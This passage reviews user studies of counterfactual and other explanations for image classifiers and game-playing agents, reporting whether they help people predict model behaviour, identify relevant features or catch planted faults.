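The intervals are too wide to rule out a useful benefit. For census records, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 15. LIME produced a significant gain of 11 points on the same records, so the experiment could detect a large effect.

One of the film reviews shows why a boundary path may not help. The classifier had labelled a sentence about a "bittersweet" film positive, and participants had to predict its answer after "bittersweet" became "teary" and two other words changed. The path showed that the answer switched for "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events", which is little help in predicting what different edits would do. A morph between two digits has the same limitation, because it shows only one way across the boundary.

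Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with more accurate predictions. For film reviews, they estimated that a rating of 5 rather than 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The enthusiasm for LAPEX's morphing is therefore weak evidence that people understood the classifier better.

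### Finding out which features matter

*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could identify the features a classifier uses. The researchers drew two imaginary animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. They also made colour and block shape vary with the type of animal, so that the classifier would learn to use them. The background and the animal's posture were unrelated to the type.

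Their counterfactuals came from an invertible network $\varphi$, which turns an image $x$ into features $z$ and can turn them back into exactly the same image. The classifier's score is $w^\top z + b$, so the image

$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}(z + \alpha w)$$

has a score that is higher by $\alpha\,w^\top w$. Changing $\alpha$ produces a row of images that runs from one animal to the other. This is a favourable case for generated images, because there is no reconstruction error and no separate decoder with its own habits. On the other hand, it works only for a classifier built in this way.

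The baseline was very simple. It showed 50 real images in five columns, from those the classifier confidently labelled Peeky to those it confidently labelled Stretchy. Participants saw one type of display and judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. Random guessing would get 50% right. These were the shares of correct answers:

| Attribute | Relevant? | Counterfactuals | Baseline |
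|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 100.0% | 85.9% |
| Colour | Yes | 82.3% | 59.2% |
| Block shape | Yes | 90.3% | 93.0% |
| Background | No | 79.0% | 95.8% |
| Posture | No | 71.0% | 70.4% |
| Average | | 84.5% | 80.8% |

The difference between the averages was not significant ($p = 0.44$). The counterfactuals helped people notice the legs and the colour, but also led more people to think the background mattered. Sixt and colleagues trained another network to measure the changes in the generated images, and found that the background changed slightly. Of the 21 people who mentioned noticing this, 12 concluded that it was relevant. Small side effects of generation can mislead people even when the main changes are correct.

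The people who chose "relevant" for the background were partly right. Changing only the background altered the classifier's label for 2.6% of images, compared with 3.9% for block shape. Sixt and colleagues counted the background as irrelevant because its effect had no consistent direction.

The averages may also make the counterfactuals look more helpful than they were. Of the 240 people in the main study, Sixt and colleagues excluded 48 whose written answers were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding. They removed 18 of the 80 people who saw counterfactuals but only 9 of the 80 who saw the baseline. If the counterfactuals caused some of the misunderstandings, the averages leave out people whom the counterfactuals confused.

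A third group saw automatically discovered "concepts", highlighted regions that were supposed to represent features the network used. They answered only 32% of the questions correctly, so a bad explanation can lead to worse answers than guessing. In all three groups, many participants expected every image to support a hypothesis, so they rejected colour as a relevant feature because they saw both blue and red animals of each type. The classifier did use colour, but only as a partial clue.

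### Catching a fault

An engineer usually wants to know whether a classifier has a fault and how to correct it. The closest experiments use agents (programs that choose actions in a game or simulation) instead of image classifiers. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) describes a test in which people without AI training decided which of two agents playing Space Invaders was flawed. One group saw generated counterfactuals, and another saw nearest-neighbour counterfactuals. Knowing that exactly one agent is flawed makes the task easier than checking a single system that may have no fault.

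*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) includes a flawed Space Invaders agent that can't see the laser cannon it controls. In the published examples, the images generated for this agent never move the cannon, even when they are meant to make the agent do the opposite of what it did. Images generated for a normal agent sometimes do move it. The images therefore contain evidence of the fault, but viewers have to notice that the cannon stays in place.

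*ACTER* (2024) used car crashes in a driving simulation to compare counterfactual sequences of actions with explanations that didn't suggest actions. Participants rated the counterfactuals as more useful, detailed and actionable, but were no better at identifying and correcting the failures with them. As in Hase and Bansal's experiment, people's opinions of an explanation poorly predicted how much it helped them.

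Even finding a fault may not lead to a better decision. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that people considered a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased, so the main study asked about individual attributes instead.

Newer interfaces aren't always better tested. In their 2026 pilot study of LatentGandr, Li and colleagues measured how closely people could reproduce a target image, along with the time and number of interactions they needed. These results show how well people can control a generator, but not what they learn about a classifier.

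None of these studies asked people to find an unknown fault in a classifier already in use. Bender and colleagues did find that their train classifier relied on rail tracks, but they were experts using their own method. Sixt and colleagues mention that Twitter users discovered, just by looking at its results, that the site's image-cropping algorithm favoured white people over people of colour. A fair test of classified neighbourhoods would therefore give one group of engineers the generated images and another group the same number of real images with the classifier's labels. Some of the classifiers should have no planted fault, so that the test also counts false alarms.
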